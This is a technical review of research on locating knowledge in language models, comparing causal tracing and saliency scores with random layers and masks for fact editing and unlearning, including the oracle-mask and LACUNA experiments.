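Tracing measures what a layer normally adds to the score of the right answer, but an edit can change that score through a layer that normally adds nothing. Suppose layer 5 adds 0 and layer 10 adds 4, and noise in the subject removes both contributions. Restoring layer 10 raises the score by 4 and restoring layer 5 leaves it unchanged, so tracing identifies layer 10. An editor can still lower the score by 6 by changing the weights of either layer so that it adds 6 less than before.

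A tracing effect depends on what a layer normally writes, while the success of an edit depends on what later layers do with the best vector the editor can make that layer write. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the contributions of five or ten others. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and note that it would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

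Tracing and ordinary editing also use different inputs. During tracing, the subject is missing and the restored layer has to supply it. During an ordinary edit, the subject is intact, so the other layers still make the old answer more likely and the edit has to outweigh their effect. Fact Forcing removes this difference, which is consistent with tracing having helped only in that case.

Tracing has been more useful for choosing the token than for choosing the layer. It drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME works better when it computes its edit there than at other tokens. Park and Jo found the same in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and much worse at tokens after the subject.

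Park and Jo's results on the choice of layer were mixed. They slid a window of four layers through each model, edited at every position, and compared the success of the edits with the average tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in later layers that tracing ranked low. Activation times gradient agreed closely with tracing in both models (0.90 and 0.98), and so did zeroing feed-forward outputs (0.95 and 0.98). A saliency score that takes little compute can therefore reproduce an average trace, but it is also a poor guide to editing wherever the trace is. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying the edits.

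Other recent methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect, and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses traces to assign formulas and worked instances of a rule to different layers.

### SaLEM and the test against random layers

Saliency methods replace the trace with a score for each layer, and the simplest of them uses activations. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) selects the layer with the largest feed-forward activations for the fact being edited, then edits that layer and its two neighbours. If some layers generally have larger activations than others, this rule will tend to pick the same layers for every fact.

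Mishra, Soliman and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers*, use gradients. Their method, SaLEM, takes examples that the model gets wrong and scores each layer by the average size of its gradients:

s_l = average over the weights in layer l of |∂L/∂θ_i|

SaLEM then edits the top-ranked layer with MEND, a small trained network that turns the gradient for an example into a weight change. MEND's developers had picked layers 10, 11 and 12 of BERT by hand. On a fact-checking task, SaLEM matched MEND's edit accuracy of 99% and did less damage to other answers, with a drop of 0.0001 instead of 0.001. Mishra and colleagues suggest that such gains come from editing one layer instead of three. But a version of SaLEM that edited three layers had the same accuracy and the same drop, so the number of layers can't explain the gain on this task. On four other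 datasets, SaLEM chose layer 10 or 11, both of which MEND's developers had already picked.

SaLEM also scored slightly higher than ROME on one measure of generalisation on GPT2-XL (64.9 against 62.7). The two methods differ in how they edit as well as where, so this doesn't show that SaLEM found a better layer. The main experiments don't test random layers or search for the best one.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, kept the editor fixed, using a more stable version of ROME, and edited every layer in turn. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the best single layer for all facts did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. Rewrite accuracy was 99.9% against 100% in GPT-2 XL, 96.7% against 96.9% in LLaMA2-7B, and 97.6% against 100% in Gemma3-12B. On another dataset, WikiBio, the gap in GPT-2 XL was larger, at 82.6% against 89.0%. The per-fact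 figures are upper bounds, because the layer for each fact was chosen after seeing the results.

They also propose their own score, LGA. For each layer, it is the dot product between the gradient of the loss on the old answer and the gradient of the loss on the new one. They exclude layers with outlying scores and choose the layer with the highest total over a sample of facts. The table gives rewrite accuracy on ZsRE.

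| How the layer was chosen | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three random layers | 85.4% | 95.8% | 82.0% |
| Causal tracing | 96.7% | 95.9% | 85.8% |
| LGA | 98.5% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| Trying every layer on a tenth of the data | 99.6% | 96.5% | 93.3% |
| Best layer in hindsight | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.6% |

In LLaMA2-7B, editing nearly any layer works, so a good result there is weak evidence for the score that chose the layer. In the other two models, LGA clearly beats random layers, though three layers are a weak control. SaLEM's score did badly in this setting. In GPT-2 XL, the layer it chose had a rewrite accuracy of 69.1%, well below the random average. On a different dataset, WikiRecent, however, it beat both tracing and LGA in the same model. SaLEM's score may suit MEND, which uses gradients, better than it suits ROME, but on this evidence it is not a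 reliable way to choose a layer.

LGA's gains can also come with lower selectivity. In Gemma3-12B, 94.2% of unrelated answers stayed the same after edits at the traced layer, compared with 77.4% at LGA's layer and 79.9% at random layers. LGA still scores higher overall, on an average of four measures.

### Weight-adjusted gradients

In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026), Datta, Liu and Chhabra, the same team, tried a different score. It is gradient times weight with the sign reversed, −θ_i × ∂L/∂θ_i, where L is the loss on the new answer. The method ranks all weights by the size of this score and picks the feed-forward layer whose weights have the highest average rank. Like LGA, it uses a tenth of the examples to choose one layer for the whole dataset.

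The overall editing score, averaged over two models and four datasets, was 3.38% higher than with causal tracing. The gain depends heavily on the model. On ZsRE, the score rose from 0.751 to 0.810 in Gemma3-12B, but only from 0.859 to 0.861 in LLaMA3.2-3B. The score in LLaMA3.2-3B fell from 0.814 to 0.803 on WikiBio and stayed the same on WikiRecent.

The only baseline in this experiment is causal tracing, which is a weak one given the results of Hase and colleagues. The experiment does not test random layers or search for the best fixed layer. A rough comparison with the best fixed layer is possible for Gemma3-12B on ZsRE, because the tracing baseline in the golden-layers study has the same overall score. The best fixed layer in that study scored 0.826, so weight-adjusted gradients achieved about four fifths of its gain over tracing. The study found that layer by trying every layer on a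 tenth of the data. A saliency score therefore mainly saves computing time, by a factor of 30 to more than 60 for LGA.

### FiDAL

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, choose a new location for every fact. Their method, FiDAL, attaches temporary multipliers to each feed-forward matrix. The weight in row r and column c becomes

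W_rc × (1 + h_r w_c)

so a matrix with m rows and n columns needs only m + n extra numbers. FiDAL trains these numbers on the fact for 60 steps while the weights themselves stay frozen. It then estimates the Fisher information of the multipliers, which measures how sharply the loss responds to them, and passes the top one or two matrices to an existing editor. Since the multipliers rescale weights, this score, like weight-adjusted gradients, measures sensitivity to relative changes.

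Xu and colleagues added FiDAL to three editors, MEMIT and the newer UnKE and AlphaEdit, and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B. The first measure below is whether the model also gives the new answer when the prompt uses another name for the subject. The second is whether the model still gives the other correct answers when a question has several.

| Editor | Other names for the subject, without and with FiDAL | Other correct answers kept, without and with FiDAL |
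|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 78.3 → 83.0 | 42.7 → 52.8 |
| UnKE | 76.8 → 82.1 | 48.6 → 61.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 75.2 → 81.4 | 60.8 → 63.4 |

Testing FiDAL with MEMIT and UnKE is a better design than comparing SaLEM with ROME, because the editor stays the same. But the number of weights edited still differs. MEMIT normally spreads its edit over several layers and UnKE changes all the weights in one layer, while FiDAL limited each editor to a single matrix. Editing fewer weights should by itself preserve more. When Xu and colleagues let FiDAL choose five matrices instead of one, the second measure for UnKE fell from 61.1 to 56.1. The experiments compare FiDAL's choice only with the editors' default layers. Comparing it with a random matrix of the same type, or with the best fixed matrix, would show how much of the gain comes from the Fisher score.

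*HiEdit* (2026) trains a policy to pick which layers to edit for each fact in Llama-3-8B, and compares it with two random-layer controls. The first gives an already trained editing network random layers only when it edits. The second also trains the network with random layers, so it can adapt to them. The learned choice beat both, most clearly at preserving unrelated facts and earlier edits. This is evidence that the choice of layer can matter for single facts, although the policy learns its choices through training rather than from a saliency score.

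### The best layer to edit and the place of storage

Even if editing the layers chosen by a saliency score worked better than editing random layers or the best fixed layer, that would show only that the score finds good places to edit. Wang and Veitch found, for truthfulness, that edits can succeed at sites that have no special role in the behaviour.

The scores are also poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Weight-adjusted gradients use the loss on the new answer, and according to Datta and colleagues SaLEM does too. If an editor gives David Lewis a new address, these gradients are large wherever a small change would make the model produce the new address, and the old address isn't used in the calculation. LGA does use the old answer, but it multiplies the gradients for the two answers, so its score can't distinguish where the old answer is stored from where the new one is easy to write.

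The best layer also changes with the measure of success. For GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, Datta and colleagues found that the best layer was 19 for accuracy on the original prompts, 17 for accuracy on rewordings, 29 for questions that require reasoning from the new fact, and 47, the last layer, for leaving unrelated answers alone. These differences can't reflect where the facts are stored, because that doesn't depend on how someone tests the edit. Layer 47 probably does best on unrelated answers because an edit there has almost no effect on any answer, including the one it is meant to change.

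## Do weights chosen by saliency beat random ones when knowledge is removed?

An editor can often rewrite a fact at many layers, so a poor choice of layer may do little harm. The choice of weights should matter more when masked fine-tuning is used to remove knowledge, because the loss pushes the model away from the forget set and the mask should keep that push from damaging anything else. If a saliency score finds the weights behind the unwanted content, training only those weights should do less damage than training a random set of the same size. Lee and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct.

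### Saliency masks against random masks

Both models first learned the whole TOFU dataset. Lee and colleagues then ranked the value vectors by activation times length, by WAGLE and by MemFlex. For each ranking, they trained the models to forget a tenth of the questions by updating only the top 10% of vectors, and compared the result with updating a random 10%. They used the negative preference optimisation (NPO) loss, which lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten relative to the model before the edit. As they define it, this loss uses no retain examples, so only the restriction to 10% of the vectors protected other content.

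Their main measure starts from extraction strength:

ES = 1 − share of the answer that the model must see before it completes the rest correctly

If David Lewis's address has ten tokens and the model needs the first four to produce the other six, ES is 0.6. Forget strength is 1 minus the average ES on the forget set, and retain strength is the average ES on the retain set. Lee and colleagues trained each model until its forget strength was almost 1, then mixed its weights with the original ones:

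θ_α = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_edited

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models that range from no forgetting to almost complete forgetting. The score is the area under the curve of retain strength against forget strength. An edit that removed the whole forget set without other damage would score 1. If retention always fell by as much as forgetting rose, the score would be 0.5.

They also report TOFU's forget quality when the edited model keeps 95% of its original utility. This metric compares the edited model with one that never saw the forget set. Zero is ideal, and more negative values are worse.

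| Vectors trained | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −20.37 | – | −21.10 |
| Random (three masks) | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| Activation times length | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

Random vectors did best on every measure, but some of the margins were small. In Llama, the areas for WAGLE and activation are only 0.004 and 0.007 below the random average. These gaps are 0.8 and 1.4 times the standard deviation across random masks, so they could easily be chance. The area for MemFlex is 0.038 below the average, a gap of more than seven standard deviations. On forget quality in Llama, all three methods did worse than the random average by three to six standard deviations.

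In OLMo, the gaps in area are between 0.040 and 0.074, at least 40 times the standard deviation. That ratio is probably inflated, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A later experiment used five seeds and retrained the model for each one. In that experiment, OLMo's areas with the same loss had a standard deviation of 0.015, and the gaps are still about three to five times that.

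The runs also used different learning rates, because Lee and colleagues chose each rate so that the model would forget almost everything. The rate was 6 × 10⁻⁵ for random vectors but only 1 × 10⁻⁵ for those chosen by activation or WAGLE. This suggests that the forget loss is more sensitive to changes in high-scoring vectors. The difference in step size, as well as the choice of vectors, could affect the damage to other content.

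Three further tests in Llama compared WAGLE with random masks. The first and third used the same learning rate for both.

| Change from the main experiment | Area, random | Area, WAGLE | Forget quality, random | Forget quality, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors | 0.521 ± 0.004 | 0.526 | −14.34 ± 0.48 | −16.82 |
| RMU, a different loss | 0.493 ± 0.003 | 0.498 | −18.95 ± 0.28 | −19.15 |
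| 80% of individual weights | 0.536 ± 0.001 | 0.532 | −11.40 ± 0.02 | −13.54 |

WAGLE's area is slightly higher in two tests and slightly lower in one. Its forget quality is worse in all three, though with RMU the gap is smaller than the standard deviation. The test in the last row follows WAGLE's original design, so averaging scores over whole vectors can't be the only reason for its poor results. But that test is a weak check on whether location matters, because a random 80% of the weights contains about 80% of the weights WAGLE chose.

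The saliency masks did worse than random ones, but they should have tied if location made no difference. This may be because the forget and retain sets contain the same kind of question about invented authors. Vectors that are very active on the forget questions are then probably active on the retain questions too, and the activation score doesn't compare the two sets to exclude such vectors. WAGLE and MemFlex do use retain gradients, but neither reliably excludes vectors that matter to both sets. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

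### Removing facts from where training put them

The scores may also have failed because they picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues fixed the location in advance:

1. They trained all the weights on the retain set only. The resulting model has never seen the forget set, so it is what a perfect removal should produce.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set. Everything the model learned from the forget set came from changes to these vectors.
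3. They removed the facts by training either the same 10%, called the oracle mask, or a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five seeds and four losses: NPO, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), DPO and RMU. WGA raises the error on forget answers, especially on tokens the model is confident about. DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal state on forget text towards a fixed random direction. The table gives the areas.

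| Loss | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | p | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 |

The oracle mask did better in four of these eight comparisons and worse in the other four, with an average difference of less than 0.001. On forget quality, it did better in five of eight. All 16 p-values were above 0.3. The result was similar on LUME, a set of 2,025 invented personal records with details such as phone numbers and email addresses, where the oracle mask scored 0.482 and the random mask scored 0.473 (p = 0.44).

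A high p-value doesn't prove that two masks are equally good. For NPO in Llama, the spread across seeds gives a rough 95% interval of −0.026 to +0.014 for the oracle's advantage, so a small advantage is still possible. A large advantage is unlikely because the differences are small for every loss in both models and don't consistently favour either mask.

The feed-forward sum helps explain how other vectors can do the job. Let T be the vectors in one layer that learned the facts, and δ_i the change that training made to vector i. On a given token, these changes add the sum of m_i δ_i to the layer's output. Another set of vectors C can cancel this by changing each of its own vectors by some ε_j so that

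sum over j in C of m_j ε_j = − sum over i in T of m_i δ_i

on every forget token. In Llama, a random 10% mask contains about 1,430 value vectors per layer. Each coordinate of the output therefore gives one equation per token and about 1,430 adjustable numbers. The 400 forget answers contain more tokens than that, so an exact solution usually won't exist. But activations on similar questions are similar, so an approximate solution may be good enough.

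Lee and colleagues tested this more directly in Llama. They trained the mask so that each feed-forward layer's output matched that of the model from step 1, instead of training on the answers. The oracle mask could in principle match that output exactly, by returning its vectors to their old values. Random masks did comparably well, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the set of weights one must modify is "not strictly determined".

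The result suggests that an editor can stop a model from giving an answer without changing the weights where the model learned it. It doesn't show that editing other weights removes the answer from the model. When the editor trains a different 10%, the vectors where the model learned the facts stay unchanged, and the edit has to counteract them. Area and forget quality depend only on the model's outputs, so they don't show whether a fact was deleted or only counteracted. This matters if David Lewis's address is in a model whose weights are public, because further training might undo an edit that only counteracts it.

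Training only the vectors in the oracle mask can still damage other content, including the retain set. These vectors were a random tenth of the model's value vectors, so they were already in use for that content before they learned the forget set. The masks are also so large that almost any random selection may work. In Llama, 10% of the value vectors is about 46,000 vectors with 188 million weights. The LACUNA testbed also fixes in advance where the knowledge is stored, but in individual weights rather than whole vectors.

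Lee and colleagues also note that they studied only feed-forward layers and that they confined new facts to 10% of the value vectors, which ordinary training doesn't do. They chose 10% because training only that share taught the model the forget set about as well as training all the weights, but the result may not carry over to facts learned in the usual way.

### The same test in an image classifier

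Habbati and colleagues tested SalUn's gradient mask in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, where they tried to remove whole classes of images, such as cats, instead of single facts. They applied SalUn's wrong-label training to one class and let it change the half of the weights in SalUn's mask, a random half, or all of them. They kept everything else the same and repeated the test for ten classes with three seeds each.

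On the CIFAR-10 dataset, all three models completely stopped recognising the class. To see whether they still represented it internally, Habbati and colleagues averaged the internal features of five images from the class and checked whether other images of the class were closest to that average. This was true of 93.2% of images with the saliency mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a model retrained without the class.

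They also used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, here five percentage points. Unlike an ordinary p-value above 0.3, this test can support a claim of no meaningful difference, and the two masks passed it (p < 0.001). But the original model's recovery rate was 94.3%, so none of the three edits had removed much of the internal representation. A better mask might still help with a loss that does remove much of it.

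On CIFAR-100, the same measure varied too much to show whether the saliency mask did better than the random one. The score of a probe trained on the features differed by only 0.4 points between the two masks. But the probe is an insensitive measure, because even a model retrained without the class scored only about five points lower than the edited models.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to the concentration of the gradient in late layers, which hold about 92% of its squared size. But their figures imply that those layers also contain about 94% of the weights, so the gradient isn't unusually concentrated there, and a random mask also draws nearly all its weights from them.

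They also argue that masks for different classes overlap heavily, but two such masks share about 57% of their weights on average, only modestly more than the 50% that two random masks of the same size would share. A mask for one class overlaps just as much with a mask computed from the retained images, which suggests that what the masks share has little to do with any particular class. The rest of each mask could be specific to its class or just noise. Comparing masks computed from each half of one class's images would help to tell which.

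A final experiment froze the last block and the output layer, which together contain about three quarters of the weights. Training only the earlier layers still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to between 0% and 4%, but on CIFAR-100 it left 59.0% of images recoverable from the five-image average, compared with 25.5% for the saliency mask. The choice of layers can therefore affect what remains in the model, even when the choice of weights within a broad mask does not.

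### Modules located by intervention

There is contrary evidence for small masks. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, removed hazardous knowledge from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Phi-4-mini-instruct. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped activations between the two. Let s be the score of the right answer minus the average score of the wrong ones. A module, such as one weight matrix, gets the score

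C = (drop in s when the hazardous question gets the harmless activation) + (rise in s when the harmless question gets the hazardous activation)

They kept the top 20% of layers, then of blocks within those layers, then of matrices within those blocks. The top 20% of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, depending on the model, so the other modules accounted for much of it.

Das and Roy then compared these modules with the same number of random ones, using the same edit. With few modules, editing the located ones generally lowered accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, substantially more than editing the random ones. As the number grew, the difference often shrank, because a larger random selection is more likely to include relevant modules. This may be one reason Lee and colleagues found no advantage with masks covering 10% of all value vectors. Their test with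 5% suggests that moderately smaller masks aren't enough to help WAGLE.

The comparison with random modules measures only the loss of hazardous knowledge, not the damage to other abilities, so the located modules might simply be ones where any edit does more harm. Das and Roy partly address this in a separate test. When they replaced the located modules with a non-specific selection, the balance between forgetting and general ability worsened in all three models, and it worsened more than when they left out any other part of the method.

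The full method lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. Gradient ascent on all the weights reached 39.8% and reportedly kept 87.4%, although the scores on the individual tests imply about 79%. These figures don't isolate the effect of choosing which weights to edit, because the full method also removes chosen directions from the weights and blocks updates that would harm general ability.

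These results also don't show that saliency scores pick better weights than random selection does. Das and Roy chose modules by intervention and used a saliency score, the absolute value of weight times gradient, only to pick the top 1% of weights inside them. They didn't compare those weights with random ones in the same modules.

### Locations that go stale during training

Even a correct location can become outdated once training begins. Suppose a model uses matrices B₁ and B₂ for a task, but unrestricted fine-tuning would shift the task to A₁ and A₂. A mask made before training freezes A₁ and A₂, so fine-tuning can't update the matrices it would otherwise have used.

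*Navigating by Old Maps* tracks such shifts in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It locates a circuit, meaning the set of connections between components that matter for a task, by swapping activations and measuring the effect on the output. It then measures how far the circuit has moved:

distance = sum over connections of |effect after training − effect before training|

Circuits moved even for examples the model had answered correctly every time before training. Connections in attention blocks moved more than those in feed-forward blocks. Because the distance is a sum, the larger number of attention components may explain some of this difference.

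To test whether locating components early helps, the study trained only 800 located components of Mistral-7B, roughly a fifth of the total, and compared this with training 800 random ones. Both did better on arithmetic than unrestricted training, but the located set had no clear advantage over the random one. Across set sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, arithmetic accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.76 with located components and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random ones.

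The study also removed two abilities, answering WMDP's biology questions and continuing repeated text, while trying to preserve general question answering.

| Components trained | Biology questions wrong | General questions right | Repeated text wrong | General questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

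The located mask beat the random one by two points on forgetting biology and 1.6 points on retention. For repeated text, both gaps were below one point. *Navigating by Old Maps* attributes this difference to feed-forward circuits, which matter more for factual knowledge and move more slowly, so an early location stays useful for longer. However, the biology gap is small, and the table doesn't report the spread across runs. Guessing would get 75% of the biology questions wrong, so the located mask also had little room to do better.

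A further experiment supports the idea that locations found before training become outdated as the model trains. The study first fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic and located the circuit in the result. It then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This worked better than training the circuit found beforehand, both on arithmetic and on the questions that the model should still answer. However, the method takes a lot of compute because it requires a full training run just to choose the mask.

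These masks came from circuits rather than saliency scores, but a fixed gradient mask such as SalUn's could become outdated in the same way. Recomputing the mask during training would keep it current, but would also let more weights change over the whole run.

Staleness doesn't explain well why the oracle and random masks tied in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Returning the oracle vectors to their earlier values would have removed the facts exactly, so freezing the other 90% didn't block the ideal solution. But any change that suppressed the answers lowered the losses, whether or not it moved the vectors back towards those values.

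## What do models with a known storage location show?

Experimenters can also use the idea behind Lee and colleagues' oracle mask to grade saliency scores. They train chosen content into chosen weights, so they know which weights store it before they compute any score.

Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking one score against another is circular when the storage location is unknown. An activation score and a gradient score may pick the same neurons for David Lewis's address because those neurons store it, or because they respond to any name. Ablation is a better reference because it measures the effect of disabling neurons. However, it shows which neurons the answer depends on, not where training stored the address, and it can miss neurons that can replace one another.

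### Hiding a sentence in a few value vectors

Chang and colleagues ran the first such test in 2023. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked a random 1% or 0.1% of its value vectors, and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence. They then measured each localisation method's recall, which is the share of the trained vectors that it found.

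They compared five methods. Three were activation times length, integrated gradients, and zeroing each neuron in turn to see how much the loss rises. The other two learn a mask. They multiply each neuron's activation by an adjustable number r_i and, with the weights frozen, minimise

loss on the sentence + λ × sum over i of |r_i|

so that the model recites the sentence with as few neurons as possible. This version is called Slimming. The other, Hard Concrete, pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1, because in the final test a neuron is either on or off.

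A second benchmark used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. The GPT2-XL set had 105 passages, including the MIT software licence and a journalist's email address. Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that each method picked for one passage, then tested the model on that passage, on the other memorised passages and on general text.

The table gives the results for GPT2-XL. For recall, each method picks as many neurons as there are trained vectors. For deletion, each method picks 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. The accuracy columns give changes in percentage points.

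| Method | Recall, 1% trained | Recall, 0.1% trained | Accuracy, target passage | Accuracy, other passages | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 47.5% | −57.1 | −4.8 | 0.11 |
| Slimming | 19.3% | 35.4% | −57.8 | −6.4 | 0.17 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 4.1% | 14.3% | −46.1 | −4.8 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3% | 13.8% | −40.8 | −3.4 | 0.05 |
| Activation times length | 2.1% | 7.5% | −29.5 | −4.7 | 0.16 |
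| Random | 1.0% | 0.1% | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.03 |

Every method beats chance, but most of the neurons they pick are wrong. Each method picks as many neurons as there are trained vectors, so recall is also the share of its picks that are correct. With 1% of the vectors trained, about 96% of the neurons that integrated gradients picked had vectors that were not trained on the new sentence.

The injection test is particularly hard for the activation score because training changed only the value vectors, not the keys that determine how strongly a neuron responds. Training could therefore make a neuron stand out only by changing its activation through earlier layers or by lengthening its value vector. The low recall is weaker evidence against activation scores for facts learned in the usual way, when training also changes the keys.

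Zeroing neurons one at a time measures a causal effect, yet it found only 4.1% of the vectors. Chang and colleagues think the learned masks do better because they consider many neurons together, which fits the evidence that neurons can replace one another. The ground truth is also imperfect because, as they acknowledge, some of the trained vectors may contribute nothing to the sentence. Training fewer vectors makes this less likely, and recall was higher with 0.1% trained than with 1%.

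### Damage to other memorised text

In the deletion test, the learned masks erased more of the target passage, while integrated gradients did less damage to other text. Comparing them at similar levels of erasure removes most of this difference, and neither method is consistently more selective. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing the 0.1% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages. Zeroing the 0.5% chosen by integrated gradients lowered it by 32.3 and 4.9 points. The same comparison slightly favours Hard Concrete in GPT2-XL but clearly favours integrated gradients in Pythia-2.8B, where Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on other passages by 3.7 points and integrated gradients by 2.1.

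The averages also hide damage to related passages. Erasing one mailing address from GPT2-XL substantially lowered accuracy on other mailing addresses, with similar effects among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method missed the neurons specific to one passage, or the model stores related passages in shared neurons. The deletion test can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows where the model stored the passages.

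However, the passages were stored in more than one layer. Zeroing neurons spread over 47 layers erased more of the target passage than zeroing the same number in any single layer except the lowest, where the edit damaged all memorised text.

### Gradient routing

Freezing all other weights works for adding one sentence to a finished model. To teach a model many facts alongside ordinary text, the mask has to change with the text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to do this. During training, every weight takes part in the model's predictions, but a mask that depends on the text decides where the gradients may flow. Their implementation replaces a layer's output a with

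mask × a + (1 − mask) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction doesn't change. Only the first term passes gradients back, so a mask of 0 blocks them and a mask of 1 leaves them as they were.

Cloud and colleagues used this to make content removable. They trained a small model on children's stories, sent the gradients from selected words in stories about trees and forests mainly to extra neurons, and deleted those neurons afterwards. The method worked even when only some of the forest stories were labelled. Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that once the extra neurons help to predict forest stories, they also reduce the error on unlabelled ones, so training pushes the rest of the model less strongly to learn the same thing.

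Routing controls which weights some text can change, but it doesn't reserve those weights for that text. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal became selective only after brief training on ordinary text and then on two biology documents, which reduced these increases to 0.18 and 0.03 respectively.

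Masking activations also leaves a gap. Suppose a mask blocks the gradient at neuron i's activation, m_i. Its key k_i then receives no update through that activation, but the gradient for its value vector is

∂L/∂v_i = m_i × ∂L/∂FF(x)

which doesn't pass through the blocked point. The value vector can therefore still learn the content that the mask should keep out. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, close this gap by computing all gradients normally and then setting those of the protected weights to zero. LACUNA uses the same approach.

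### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues injected synthetic personal data into two models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights, which exclude the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The training mixture also contained 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, which could change any weight.

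Three groups supplied the forget set and three others supplied the retain set. The oracle mask for forgetting therefore covers 15% of the maskable weights, and a different 15% stores the retained people's data. The tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, and include only people whose data the model had memorised.

LACUNA evaluates the changes that a removal method makes to the weights, not a saliency score computed beforehand. It gives each weight a number based on one of three measures: how much the method changed the weight, whether the change reversed the one made during injection, or how the change compares with the same edit in a model without the injection. Precision is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask gets a higher number than a random weight outside it. It is 0.5 for a method that ignores the storage location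 and 1 for perfect separation. Boglioni and colleagues report the most favourable of the three measures for each method.

They tested three removal methods and an oracle. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward layers 4 to 8 while trying to preserve other facts, MemFlex picks modules by comparing gradients, and SimNPO trains the model to make the forget answers less likely, without a localisation step. The oracle trains only the weights in the forget mask, using Gradient Difference on both the forget and retain sets.

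The table gives the results for email addresses. Token accuracy is the share of an answer's tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding tokens. The last four columns are for the 7B model.

| Method | Precision, 1B | Forget token accuracy, 1B | Forget token accuracy | Retain token accuracy | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
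| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

The oracle's precision of 0.915 is high by construction, because the oracle can't change any weight outside the mask. If precision depended only on the size of each change, 0.915 would mean that about 17% of the weights inside the mask hadn't changed.

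The design also makes it nearly impossible for some methods to score well. The masks are scattered at random over individual weights, so every large module and almost every neuron contains about the same share of storage weights. Choosing particular neurons or modules therefore can't raise a method's precision much. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within only the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit, and it was no better. In early tests, the model memorised the data about as well when the masks were made of whole neurons and attention heads. A version of LACUNA with such masks would be a fairer test of most localisation methods. The existing version could test methods that score individual weights, such as SalUn and WAGLE, but the study doesn't include them.

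On the 7B model, the oracle is the only method that does well on every measure. After MemFlex, the model forgets just as thoroughly and still ranks the retained tokens first, but it gives the complete retained answers a probability near zero. SimNPO preserves those answers but lowers the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data. On the 1B model, SimNPO lowers it by less than 3 points, so low precision does not inevitably cause such a large loss of general knowledge.

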